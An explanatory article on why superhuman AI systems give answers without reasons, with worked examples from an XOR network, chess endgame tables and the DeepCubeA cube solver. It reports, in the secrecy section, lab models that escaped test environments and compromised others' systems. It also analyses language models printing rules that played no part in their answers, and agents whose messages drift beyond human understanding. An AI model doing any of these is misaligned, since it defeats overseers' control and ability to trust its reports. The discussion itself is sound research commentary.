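# Black-box AI: why superhuman systems give answers without reasons, and what people can learn from them

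## What a black box is, and what counts as explaining a solution

In computer science, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see, but whose inner workings they either cannot see or cannot read as reasons. Many superhuman systems, meaning AI systems that do a given task better than the best people, are black boxes. They pick chess moves or predict the shapes of proteins, often without explaining why the answer is right in a way that a person could follow and use again. The answer alone may be enough for a user, but someone who hopes to learn from the system also needs the explanation.

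Forest Agostinelli, a computer scientist at the University of South Carolina whose programs solve the Rubik's Cube, wrote in February 2021 that a black-box AI "simply spits out solutions without giving reasons" and that AIs "make terrible teachers" (Agostinelli, 2021, *How explainable artificial intelligence can help humans innovate*). The cube, for example, has more than 10¹⁹ arrangements, yet a person can solve it with a short guide (form a cross, put the corner pieces in place, and so on) that is easy to remember and works from many starting points. A program's list of turns for one scrambled cube contains no such guide. Agostinelli hoped that AI able to explain itself would one day teach people facts that nobody had yet discovered.

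This claim dates from 2021, and part of it is now out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language models, which are programs trained to continue text, now produce reasons for almost any answer on request. Taken literally, "without giving reasons" no longer describes AI in general, though whether those reasons are any good is a separate question. The other half of the claim, that a machine without reasons teaches badly, can't be established by logic alone, since apprentices learn a good deal from masters who explain nothing. We can only find out how much people learn from unexplained answers by measuring it.

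### Three meanings of "black box"

Engineers first used the term "black box" for a way of studying things by their function. During the Second World War, the Radiation Laboratory at MIT housed radar components such as amplifiers and receivers in black-speckled cases, and engineers came to think of each case in terms of what it did. W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of control systems, gave the idea a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His example was a sealed device from an alien source. An experimenter flips its switches, notes each change of sound or movement of a dial, and in time can predict what the next flip will do. But the experimenter cannot work out from this record exactly what is inside, because indefinitely many electrical circuits produce the same outward behaviour, as Claude Shannon showed. In black-box testing, software testers deliberately ignore a program's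 source code, even when it is available, and compare the program's outputs with its specification.

Lawyers and regulators more often use "black box" to mean a system that is kept secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls it "proprietary opacity" when a system's operators choose to conceal it, a pattern that the legal scholar Frank Pasquale documented in finance and search engines. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses "shallow opacity" for much the same situation, in which the party in power could find a justification for the output if it wanted to. For example, if a bank scored loan applicants with a simple five-term formula and told them nothing about it, they would still face a black box.

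Secrecy also surrounds the most capable AI models. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz cites research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that got beyond their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed this themselves, and outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify it. Publishing information about the models, or giving an inspector the right to examine them, would remove this kind of secrecy.

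Neither would cure the kind that matters here, in which every number in the system is visible but the numbers don't explain its answers. Two remarks from the spring of 2025 are both correct, though they seem to contradict each other, because one is about the numbers and the other is about the reasons. Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, observed in an article that China Daily carried: "Everything that happens inside the model is fully known to us." Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", a line that Urbain quoted in *Inner workings of AI an enigma*. A developer can record every value that passes through a model while it produces an answer and still not know why the answer is right.

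The problem already existed in 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network to steer a Humvee by copying a human driver. The vehicle did well until it came to a bridge and swerved. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (Scientific American, 2016) reports that Pomerleau had built the system and could inspect all of it, but still had to find the fault from outside, by testing its responses to many images. The network had used roadside grass to judge the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass. Pomerleau treated the network as a black box in the engineers' sense because it was already one in the other sense, in that he could see all its numbers but couldn't tell from them why it steered as it did.

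### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by training rather than written by hand. It consists of simple units. As Stanford University's *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* explains, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a fixed number called the bias, and passes the total through a non-linear function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

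Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), and should output 1 only when exactly one input is on. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. According to Adam Mickiewicz University's *The XOR Problem*, it is the simplest yes-or-no function that a single-layer network cannot compute. To see why a single unit fails, let it output 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are off, so b ≤ 0. It must output 1 when only one input is on, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The unit therefore also outputs 1 when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

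Two more units between the inputs and the output, which engineers call hidden units, remove the obstacle. The following network produces the same hidden values and outputs as the worked solution in RoboSathi's *XOR Problem*:

h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

y = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0

There are only four possible inputs, so one can run them all.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
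| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (from −1) | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The network is right every time. It consists of nine numbers: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0. None of them stands for "exactly one", or for either word alone. If the −2 is changed to −1, the output in the last row of the table becomes 1, and the network computes "at least one input is on" instead. The −2 determines which of the two rules the network computes, but only in combination with the other eight numbers.

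A person can still work out a reason for the network's answers. The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, and the second gives the excess over one. The output is the count minus twice the excess, so counts of 0 and 1 stay the same and a count of 2 becomes 0. This is a good explanation, but it came from a person thinking about the network, which outputs only a 0 or a 1.

The explanation belongs to this set of numbers and not to the task. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois solve the same problem with a step function, which outputs 1 for a positive total and 0 otherwise:

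h₁ = step(−1·x₁ − 1·x₂ + 0.5)

h₂ = step(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1.5)

y = step(−1·h₁ − 1·h₂ + 0.5)

In this network, the first hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are off, and the second only when both are on. The output turns on when both hidden units are off. This network gives the same four answers as the other one, but it computes neither a count nor an excess. Someone who saw only the four answers could not tell which network had produced them, which is a small example of Shannon's point. They could tell the networks apart with an input outside the original four, such as x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0, for which the ReLU network gives 0.4 and the step network gives 0.

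These toy cases bear on a dispute about whether neural networks must remain black boxes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that any system based on neural networks is opaque both in practice and in principle. That is too strong as a claim about every network, because a patient reader can understand both of the neural networks above. Researchers in interpretability try to explain what happens inside large trained networks in terms that people can understand. According to the China Daily article, Amodei was optimistic in 2025 that the key to fully deciphering AI would be found within two years, by the spring of 2027.

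Size is the obvious difficulty. In 2016 the roboticist Hod Lipson said, in the article that Scientific American carried, that a neural network had millions of adjustable numbers. A model made by Eureqa, a program that looks for short formulas to fit data, usually had a dozen. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion. At one number a second, a person could read the XOR network in nine seconds, a network of a million numbers in under twelve days, and Kimi K2 in about 32,000 years. The reader would then still have to do the work that the XOR network needed, on a system in which each piece of knowledge may be spread over many weights.

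There may also be no short reason to find. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician in Paris, argued in the same article that some knowledge is hard to put into words. He gave the example of doctors, who take twenty years to become good because the information is not in books. If that is true of some tasks, a network could be right for definite reasons that are too long for anyone to use. The XOR example can't settle this, because its rule was short from the start.

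### Checking an answer, explaining it, reporting how it came about

People who ask a machine to "explain itself" may want any of three things. A check establishes that the answer is right. An explanation of the solution shows why the answer is right, in terms a person can follow and use again. A report of the process describes how the system reached the answer, and it is faithful if it matches the computation that took place.

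A school sum shows the difference between checking an answer, explaining why it is right, and explaining how someone reached it. Suppose a pupil writes that 47 + 38 = 85, and the teacher confirms it with a calculator. This check is sound, but it doesn't show why the two numbers make 85 or how the pupil got there.

The teacher then explains to the class how to add 47 and 38: 7 and 8 make 15, so you write the 5 and carry the 1, and then 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8. Anyone who understands this can also add 56 and 29. But it may not be how the pupil got the answer; perhaps the pupil added 40 to 47 and took away 2. Understanding the method also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a pupil who can explain carrying perfectly may still forget to add the 1 and write 75, a mistake that only a check would catch.

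Suppose instead that the pupil says, "I copied it from the next desk." This accurately describes how the pupil got the answer, but it doesn't explain why 47 and 38 make 85 or show that the neighbour was right. A more cunning pupil would copy the answer and then recite the rule for carrying when the teacher asked. The answer and explanation would both be correct, but the teacher would wrongly believe that the pupil had used the rule, and could not detect the copying from the explanation alone.

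AI research also produces correct answers without explanations. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a neural network, trained on simulated orbits, that could predict the movements of planets but failed to uncover the laws behind them. Anyone with the orbits could check the predictions, but physicists did not get a force law they could apply to new problems. The article compares this with the thousand years in which astronomers predicted the sky using epicycles, circles upon circles that fitted the motions well but were the wrong explanation for them.

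How much a missing explanation matters depends on what a person wants. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, was not satisfied with a program that could tell cats from dogs, because a scientist wants to say what the difference is. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist at Google, complained that "the knowledge gets baked into the network, rather than into us". Both were asking for explanations of the solution in a *Nature* article that *Scientific American* reprinted in 2016. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, said in the same article that scientists should worry less, since everyone trusts their own brain with no idea how it works.

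Baldi's reply is strong against a demand for reports, since people rely on human experts who cannot observe their own neurons. It is much weaker against a demand for explanations, because a mathematician can teach a proof to a student without knowing which brain cells produced it, and the student can then use the proof to prove something else.

### Michie's three grades

If explaining something means enabling another person to do something with it, we can test whether an explanation succeeds. Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain, laid the ground for such a test in *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), which graded learning programs on more than their accuracy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates the grades. A weak learner predicts better as it learns from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in an explicit symbolic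 form, such as a rule. An ultra-strong learner communicates that rule to a person in a form that measurably improves their performance beyond what they could achieve by studying the data alone.

The last condition makes the third grade a strong test. People can learn from examples alone, so a rise in their scores after a lesson is weak evidence that the lesson helped. A fair trial gives one group the examples and another group the same examples plus the machine's lesson, then tests both groups on new cases. If the second group does no better, the lesson added nothing to the examples, even if people found it clear.

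The XOR network shows how far apart the upper two grades can be. We can write the whole network as one formula, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where max(0, …) means "the number, or zero if it is negative". The formula is explicit and symbolic, but most people would not understand the rule from reading it. They would understand the sentence "exactly one input is on" at once. Even so, no machine could earn the third grade by teaching that sentence, because anyone who looks at the four rows of the table can find the rule unaided. The third grade requires a task that people fail to learn from examples but can learn from an explanation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* records that Muggleton and colleagues found such a task in 2018. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), the explanations that language models generated were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy.

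*Learning to Play* (2026) places most of modern machine learning in the weak grade of this scale, including AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The grade is fair for what such programs supply by themselves, but it doesn't settle what people can learn from them with effort. Reading the XOR network was a small example of such learning.

Language models are hard to place on the scale. When Michie wrote, a program that learned a symbolic rule normally used that rule to make its predictions, so printing the rule both explained the solution and reported the process. A language model can print a rule that played no part in its answer. The text appears to meet the strong grade, but readers cannot tell from it whether the rule expresses what the model learned. The ultra-strong test cannot tell them either, because it measures only whether a lesson helps the learner.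 An unfaithful account of the machine's workings can be an excellent lesson, as the cunning pupil's recital of the rule for carrying would have been for the rest of the class.

### The state of understanding in 2026

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in *Science* in 2026 that AI is advancing fast enough to outpace people's understanding of how it works. Their argument, as TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports it, extends beyond unreadable weights to AI systems that now help design and refine other AI systems. With each cycle, performance may rise while people, who can still see the outcomes, find the mechanisms harder to explain. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. In Pomerleau's case, a person had devised the training and could say what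 it was for. When an AI system devises the training of its successor, people may lack the reasons for the design as well as the reasons for the answers.

Their other term, interactional opacity, concerns AI agents that exchange messages with one another. These messages could drift away from the language and reasoning patterns that people know. The agents' behaviour would remain coherent among themselves but become harder for outsiders to interpret.

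Horvitz and West hold that even partial understanding is useful, particularly when it exposes a risk early, and they do not ask that people understand every parameter. They want systems that contribute to their own development to generate explanations and supporting information for people to examine, which corresponds to Michie's strong grade. The ultra-strong grade would also require that people understand more after examining the explanations, and trials would be needed to test this. Horvitz and West also worry about the possibility that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". They are warning about a trend and do not estimate how much understanding people have lost, which would be hard to do without some measure like Michie's.

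General statements like Agostinelli's cover very different systems, and three questions help to tell them apart. The first is who can check the answer. Anyone can check some answers by hand, but others require a computer or an experiment that takes years. The second is where the reason is missing. The machine may never have contained a reason, may contain one scattered through its weights, or may print one that played no part in producing the answer. The third is what people learned, and how anyone found out. Comparing scores on new problems between people who were given a lesson and people who studied the same answers without it provides better evidence than users' frequent reports that a machine has changed how they think.

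## Chess endgame tables: perfect play with no reasons attached

A chess endgame table is a file that lists every position with a given small set of pieces and records the result of each when both sides play perfectly. To choose a move, a player looks up the positions that the legal moves would produce and picks the best entry. No person or machine can play better. The system has no neural network, and programmers understand every line of the short program that builds the table. Yet a player who looks up a position finds only a result and a number, such as "White wins in 23 moves", with no explanation.

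### Working backwards from checkmate

Ordinary chess programs look ahead from the position on the board. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed to solve endgames in the opposite direction, starting from positions where the game is already over. Programmers call this retrograde analysis, and it takes five steps:

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
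2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent.
4. Mark a position as lost if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions already marked as won for the opponent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add no new marks. Every position still unmarked is a draw.

The table for a simple counter game is small enough to print. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces an empty pile has lost, like a player in checkmate. From one or two counters, a player can empty the pile and win. From three, either move leaves the opponent with one or two, so three is a losing position. From four or five, a player can leave three and win, and so on up the table.

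| Counters in the pile | Player to move | Turns left with best play | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | has lost | 0 | none |
| 1 | wins | 1 | take 1 |
| 2 | wins | 1 | take 2 |
| 3 | loses | 2 | none |
| 4 | wins | 3 | take 1 |
| 5 | wins | 3 | take 2 |
| 6 | loses | 4 | none |
| 7 | wins | 5 | take 1 |
| 8 | wins | 5 | take 2 |

This game has no draws, but adding one rule creates them. Suppose a player who faces exactly six counters may put one back. Taking counters from six still loses, so the player puts one back, making seven. The opponent's best reply is to take one, so the pile alternates between six and seven forever. Retrograde analysis never marks either pile, or any larger one.

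In the original game, a person who looks at the table soon notices that the lost piles are the multiples of three. They are lost because the opponent can answer one counter with two and two with one, so that each pair of turns removes exactly three. Anyone who understands this can play perfectly without a table, even with a million counters. But the table doesn't contain this reason, and the program didn't use it to fill the table in. It followed five steps that would work just as well if the table had no pattern.

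### How far the tables reach

*Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980) gives the size of a small chess table. Four pieces on 64 squares have 64⁴, or about 17 million, arrangements. Board symmetry cuts this to about two million entries, which take up roughly 1.5 megabytes at six bits each. Larger tables depend on smaller ones, because a capture leads to a position with fewer pieces.

The complete tables for seven pieces, including the two kings, cover about 424 trillion positions. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. It fills 18.4 terabytes. The longest forced win with seven pieces takes 549 moves, more than ten times the length of an ordinary game. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some shorter forced wins from six-piece tables and said, "It's like being revealed the Meaning of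 Life, but it's in Estonian." He found that a grandmaster understands them no better than a beginner does.

There are about 38,000 trillion positions with eight pieces. In February 2026 the free chess website Lichess published a partial table by Marc Bourzutschky, which covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file. According to Lichess' *Op1*, these are only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach in practice. The table takes up about 69 terabytes. Lichess describes the full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon".

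People have learned facts from these unexplained answers. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops with a certain defensive set-up. Tables showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves. The new table also confirms at once that Black had only one drawing move on move 66 of the ninth game in the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, which analysts had taken about thirty years to establish convincingly.

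A player who wants to know how to win gets less help. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) points out that "better" and "worse" lose their meaning in a table, where a position is only won, drawn or lost. Players usually give reasons in terms of better and worse, as when they say that a king is better in the centre.

### Walter Browne against the queen-versus-rook table

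In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, gave the chess program Belle a table for king and queen against king and rook. The newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess* explains that this usually looks like an easy win for the queen because defenders do not know how to make it hard. Grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen against Belle. Under the fifty-move rule, the defender can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had fifty moves to win the rook or give mate. With perfect play, the side with the queen can mate within 35 moves from any won position.

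Browne failed in the first game, which stopped after 45 moves when he conceded that fifty would not be enough, according to *Browne v Belle*, a Chess.com post by DavidMMIX. In the rematch, a better-prepared Browne captured the rook on move 50, the last one available. During the final sixteen moves, he repeatedly put Belle in zugzwang, a position where any move makes matters worse.

The rematch suggests that a strong player can improve against an opponent that explains nothing. Browne had to find the method himself, since Belle only defended. But two games by one player are weak evidence, and they don't show how much Browne learned from the first game and how much from preparing for the second.

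In *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Peter Jansen (1992) studied the same endgame with more players. He used the table to measure the errors in 24 games by masters, and to test rules of thumb, such as giving check or aiming for zugzwang, at each distance from the win. He then wrote a defending program that combined the table with knowledge of the mistakes people tend to make. People made larger errors on average against this program than against one that used only the table. The number of moves to mate is therefore an imperfect guide to how difficult people find a position, and a teacher would need to know both.

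### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, who worked on chess endgames at Edinburgh, saw that people can't use a solution that needs too much memory or too much calculation. A table needs an enormous memory and almost no calculation, while a short program that searches through the possible moves needs the reverse. People remember little and calculate slowly, so they can only use knowledge between these extremes, in a range Michie called the human window. The rule "leave a multiple of three" is well inside it, since a player has only one line to remember and one division to do.

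Michie and colleagues looked for chess rules of this kind. In *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (1982), Michie's student Niblett studied how to check endgame strategies written for machines. Tables were useful because they supplied both examples for a program to learn a rule from and answers to test the rule against. Even so, according to Imperial College London's *Learning rules from chess databases*, quite simple chess problems defeated learning programs that did well on practical tasks. One such problem, posed by Michie and three colleagues in 1989, was to recognise illegal positions with a king and rook against a king.

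Correct rules could also be hard to understand. Researchers used a program named ID3 to learn decision trees, or branching series of questions, that predicted how many moves a position was from the win. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) recounts that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees. A later project limited each definition to about seven clauses, because psychologists had estimated that people hold about seven items in short-term memory. The resulting definitions covered optimal play only for positions at most one move from the end.

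John Nunn, an English grandmaster, did the same job by hand and wrote three books from detailed study of the tables. Rubery's column gives an example from the queen against rook endgame. The table lists one position as mate in 19 moves, and Nunn recognises it as a "third-rank defence" that is particularly useful in practice. A player who knows this name and set-up can look for the defence in other positions, but the move count does not help with that.

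### Whether a short reason must exist

Michie and Nunn assumed that the tables contained something a person could use. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that this is always true of advanced AI. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Suppose a bank's neural network uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and its weight would be accurate, but would tell the applicant nothing useful. One that gave only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but not completely accurate, because the decision might have been different without the other 98.

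The longest wins in the tables fit this dilemma. For Yampolskiy, the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct. A chess program could justify giving up its queen, for example, by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. A proof of the same kind exists for the 549-move win, but it must cover every possible reply, so nobody could grasp it as a reason.

Yampolskiy also argues mathematically, treating an explanation as a way to compress information without losing any. A table of eight positions, each either won or lost, can be filled in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255 strings are shorter than eight bits, so at least one table has no description shorter than itself. The same holds for tables of any size.

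This proves that some tables cannot have a short exact reason, but chess tables are not among them. The rules of chess and the five steps of retrograde analysis fit on a few pages and together determine all 424 trillion entries, so the tables already have a very short description. That description requires too much calculation to be useful to a player at the board, which places it outside Michie's window. Counting can't settle whether there is also a rule that people can both remember and apply. Yampolskiy adds that some true mathematical statements have no proof, but this can't apply to an endgame table, since each entry has a finite proof that a computer has already worked through.

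Yampolskiy concludes that no "non-trivial explanation" can be both accurate and understandable. This is too strong unless "non-trivial" means "too hard to understand". The rule "leave a multiple of three" is accurate for infinitely many piles, and a child can follow it. Yampolskiy does accept that programs for simple games such as noughts and crosses are explainable, and he is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems that work without restriction. It is reasonable to expect difficulty with those systems, but his argument includes no test for whether a particular problem has a usable reason.

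The other side of the dilemma, that a short explanation will be inaccurate, may also matter less than it seems. Beginners learn to win with king and rook against king by confining the lone king to a smaller and smaller part of the board. This method doesn't accurately describe the table's moves, and it often takes longer than the table's play, which needs at most 16 moves, but it wins every time.

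Even computers gain little from exact endgame knowledge in practical play. *Tablebase suggestion*, a discussion on the forum TalkChess, includes a test in which the chess program Stockfish played 50,000 games against a copy of itself that could consult six-piece tables. The version without tables scored 49.8 per cent, which shows that the exact entries rarely decided a game. Stockfish searches far more positions than a person could, so people cannot learn from its approximate knowledge.

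### Trials of machine-learned rules

To test whether people can learn from a machine's rules, researchers used problems much simpler than chess and inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces written logical rules instead of weights. In 2018, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, by Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues, reported the trial that the previous section mentioned as the first to meet Michie's highest grade. The 2025 work on language models shares that title.

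The task was a disguised family tree. It concerned invented chemicals, some pairs of which gave off heat, and the hidden rule was "is a grandparent of". The participants were 43 cognitive science students with some training in logic programming. One group of 22 tried to find the rule from examples. Only one succeeded, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. They then read the four rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24.

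Practice on the first test might explain some of this rise. But a separate group of 21 students, who did an unrelated task and then went straight to the rules, averaged 4.33 on their only test, and the difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not statistically significant. The rules therefore helped a great deal with something people could hardly learn from the examples. The students took the test right after reading the rules, so the trial does not show how much they remembered later.

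Another experiment in the same paper, with 78 other students, suggests that recognizing a familiar idea behind a rule helps people understand it. The students read rules with meaningless or ordinary names and tried to name the relation each set defined. For "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, compared with 3.08 for those who named it wrongly. Muggleton and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, because students who were better at the questions may also have found the name more easily.

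Ai and colleagues then asked whether explanations could do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as an "Island Game", in which a player wins by holding three territories on one island or three with the same resource. A program learned rules for positions that the player could win in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule, for instance, is to make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still empty. Your opponent can block only one of your two pairs.

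The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose scores on a first test were neither very high nor very low. Everyone answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more. During training, one group of 29 learned only which of two moves was right. The other 29 also received explanations in words and pictures, based on the program's rules.

| Positions to win in | Effect of the explanations | Significance |
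|---|---|---|
| One move | No clear difference | – |
| Two moves | Higher scores than the group without explanations | p = 0.028 |
| Three moves | Scores fell after the explanations | p = 0.005 |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", an idea close to Michie's. To help people, a rule must be small enough to learn, and applying it must take less effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saved no effort, because people could just look for the winning move. The three-move rule had seven parts, and the researchers suggest that people learned only some of them and played worse than they would have without the rule.

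The harm is better supported than the benefit. Since the experiment compared three kinds of position, a cautious statistician would want a p-value below about 0.017, and only the three-move result meets that threshold. The explanation for the harm is less certain. The researchers used written answers from participants in the same study to estimate how large a rule people could manage, so the window still needs a test on new people. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. Many of the adults in those trials already played well, and the researchers thought the explanations had overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

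A rule too long to learn at once may still be learnable in stages. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, found that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some also rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Chess players already do this when they exchange pieces to reach a simpler endgame they know how to win. In the longest wins, however, the first such exchange can be hundreds of moves away. In 2006 Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position with queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight in which the winning side needs 517 moves to reach that exchange. Anyone who wanted to teach that win in stages would have to find the stages first, because the table gives only the number of moves left.

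## The Rubik's Cube solver DeepCubeA and the attempt to make it teach

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, roughly 100,000 times as many as the complete seven-piece chess tables hold and too many to store in a table. In 2019, Forest Agostinelli and three colleagues at the University of California, Irvine published DeepCubeA, a program that uses a neural network to estimate what such a table would contain. It solved every cube in its tests, more than half of them in the fewest possible moves, but gave no reasons for its moves. Agostinelli has since tried to turn it into a teacher.

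### Learning the distance to the solved cube

*Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search* (Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, 2019) counts a quarter turn of one face as a move. Each of the six faces can turn in two directions, so every position allows twelve moves, and no position is more than 26 moves from solved. DeepCubeA's network estimates the fewest moves needed to solve a given position, which computer scientists call the cost-to-go.

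Random turning almost never solves a cube, so a program that waited for a lucky success would have nothing to learn from. DeepCubeA's training therefore starts at the end. The program takes a solved cube, scrambles it with between 1 and 30 random turns, and uses the result as a training example. It can't take the number of turns as the distance, because some of them may cancel out. Instead, it works out a target for each position s from the network's current estimates, J, for the positions one move away:

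target for J(s) = the minimum, over the twelve moves, of 1 + J(next position)

The program fixes J at 0 for the solved cube. Under the formula, the distance from any other position is one move plus the distance from the best position that one move can reach.

Suppose the network currently estimates that a position is 9 moves from solved. The table shows invented numbers for three of the twelve moves.

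| Move | Estimate for the next position | 1 + estimate |
|---|---|---|
| R (right face clockwise) | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| U (top face clockwise) | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| F′ (front face anticlockwise) | 9.1 | 10.1 |

If the other nine moves are no better, the target is 7.5, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower its estimate from 9 towards 7.5.

The 6.5 is only an estimate, but the network can still learn from it because the zero for the solved cube is exact, and correct values spread outwards from there. If every estimate starts at 0 and each round of updates is perfect, then after one round every unsolved position has the value 1, which is right for those one move from solved. After two rounds, every position more than one move from solved has the value 2, which is right for those two moves away, and so on. Retrograde analysis fills in a chess table in the same order, starting from checkmate.

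A real network only approximates these updates. After 10 billion examples and 36 hours of training, DeepCubeA's estimates were less accurate for positions far from solved, but they still ranked positions correctly by difficulty.

### Searching with the estimates

With perfect estimates, a program could solve the cube by always moving to the position with the lowest one. Since the estimates are imperfect, DeepCubeA uses them to guide a method called weighted A* search. It keeps a list of the positions it has reached and gives each a score:

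f = λg + h

Here g is the number of moves made so far, h is the network's estimate of the number left, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The program takes the position with the lowest score, tries all twelve moves from it, and adds the resulting positions to the list. It stops when the solved cube has the lowest score.

Suppose the program reached the position in the table after four moves, and that λ is 0.6, the value Agostinelli and colleagues used for the cube. Playing U brings the total to five moves, with an estimated 6.5 left, so its score is 0.6 × 5 + 6.5 = 9.5. The scores for R and F′ are 11.2 and 12.1. But the list may also include a position from an earlier branch, reached after two moves, with an estimate of 8. Its score is 0.6 × 2 + 8 = 9.2, so the program explores that position before the one U leads to. If λ were 0, the program would ignore the moves already made and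 continue with U. Larger values of λ generally give shorter solutions but take longer to find them. To save time, the real program explores the 10,000 best positions on its list at once.

The researchers tested DeepCubeA on 1,000 cubes, each scrambled with at least 1,000 random turns. They compared it with a solver by Tomas Rokicki that uses large lookup tables and group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to always find a shortest solution.

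| | Rokicki's solver | DeepCubeA |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes solved | 100% | 100% |
| Solved by a shortest path | 100% | 60.3% |
| Average solution | 20.67 moves | 21.50 moves |
| Average time | 2.20 seconds | 24.22 seconds |
| Average time on three positions 26 moves from solved | 13,561 seconds | 18.77 seconds |
| Memory for the tables or network | 182 GB | 0.06 GB |

When DeepCubeA missed a shortest solution, its solution was only two or four moves longer. On ordinary cubes, though, Rokicki's solver was eleven times faster and always found a shortest solution. DeepCubeA's advantage was that nobody had to supply the mathematics. The same training method worked for sliding-tile puzzles and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes.

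DeepCubeA was also a large improvement on its predecessor, DeepCube. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018), DeepCube took a median of ten minutes per cube, while a solver based on group theory took under a second. Another learned solver soon overtook DeepCubeA. Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a network only to predict the last turn of a random scramble, and achieved a better balance between solution length and the amount of computation.

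### Where the reason goes missing

DeepCubeA's network takes in the colours of all 54 stickers, passes them through about 14.6 million weights and produces a single number. A cube that mainly needs work on its corners and one that mainly needs work on its edges can both produce a 14. The network may represent that difference internally, but the search receives only the number.

The search does record why the program preferred U to R in the example, which is that U's score of 9.5 was lower than R's 11.2. This record is faithful to the process, but it doesn't explain why turning the top face brings the cube closer to solved.

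The positions along the way don't help a learner much either. Reversing a solution gives a scramble, so halfway through a shortest solution of 20 moves, the cube looks like one scrambled with ten turns. Most people would see no progress since the start, and there is no intermediate goal a learner could name. Stephen McAleer, one of DeepCubeA's creators, told Gizmodo that its moves look very different from a person's because it aims to use as few as possible.

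The public web page *Solve the Rubik's Cube Using Deep Learning* shows DeepCubeA's solution to any scramble one turn at a time. Agostinelli conceded that a person would find it hard to learn to solve the cube from it.

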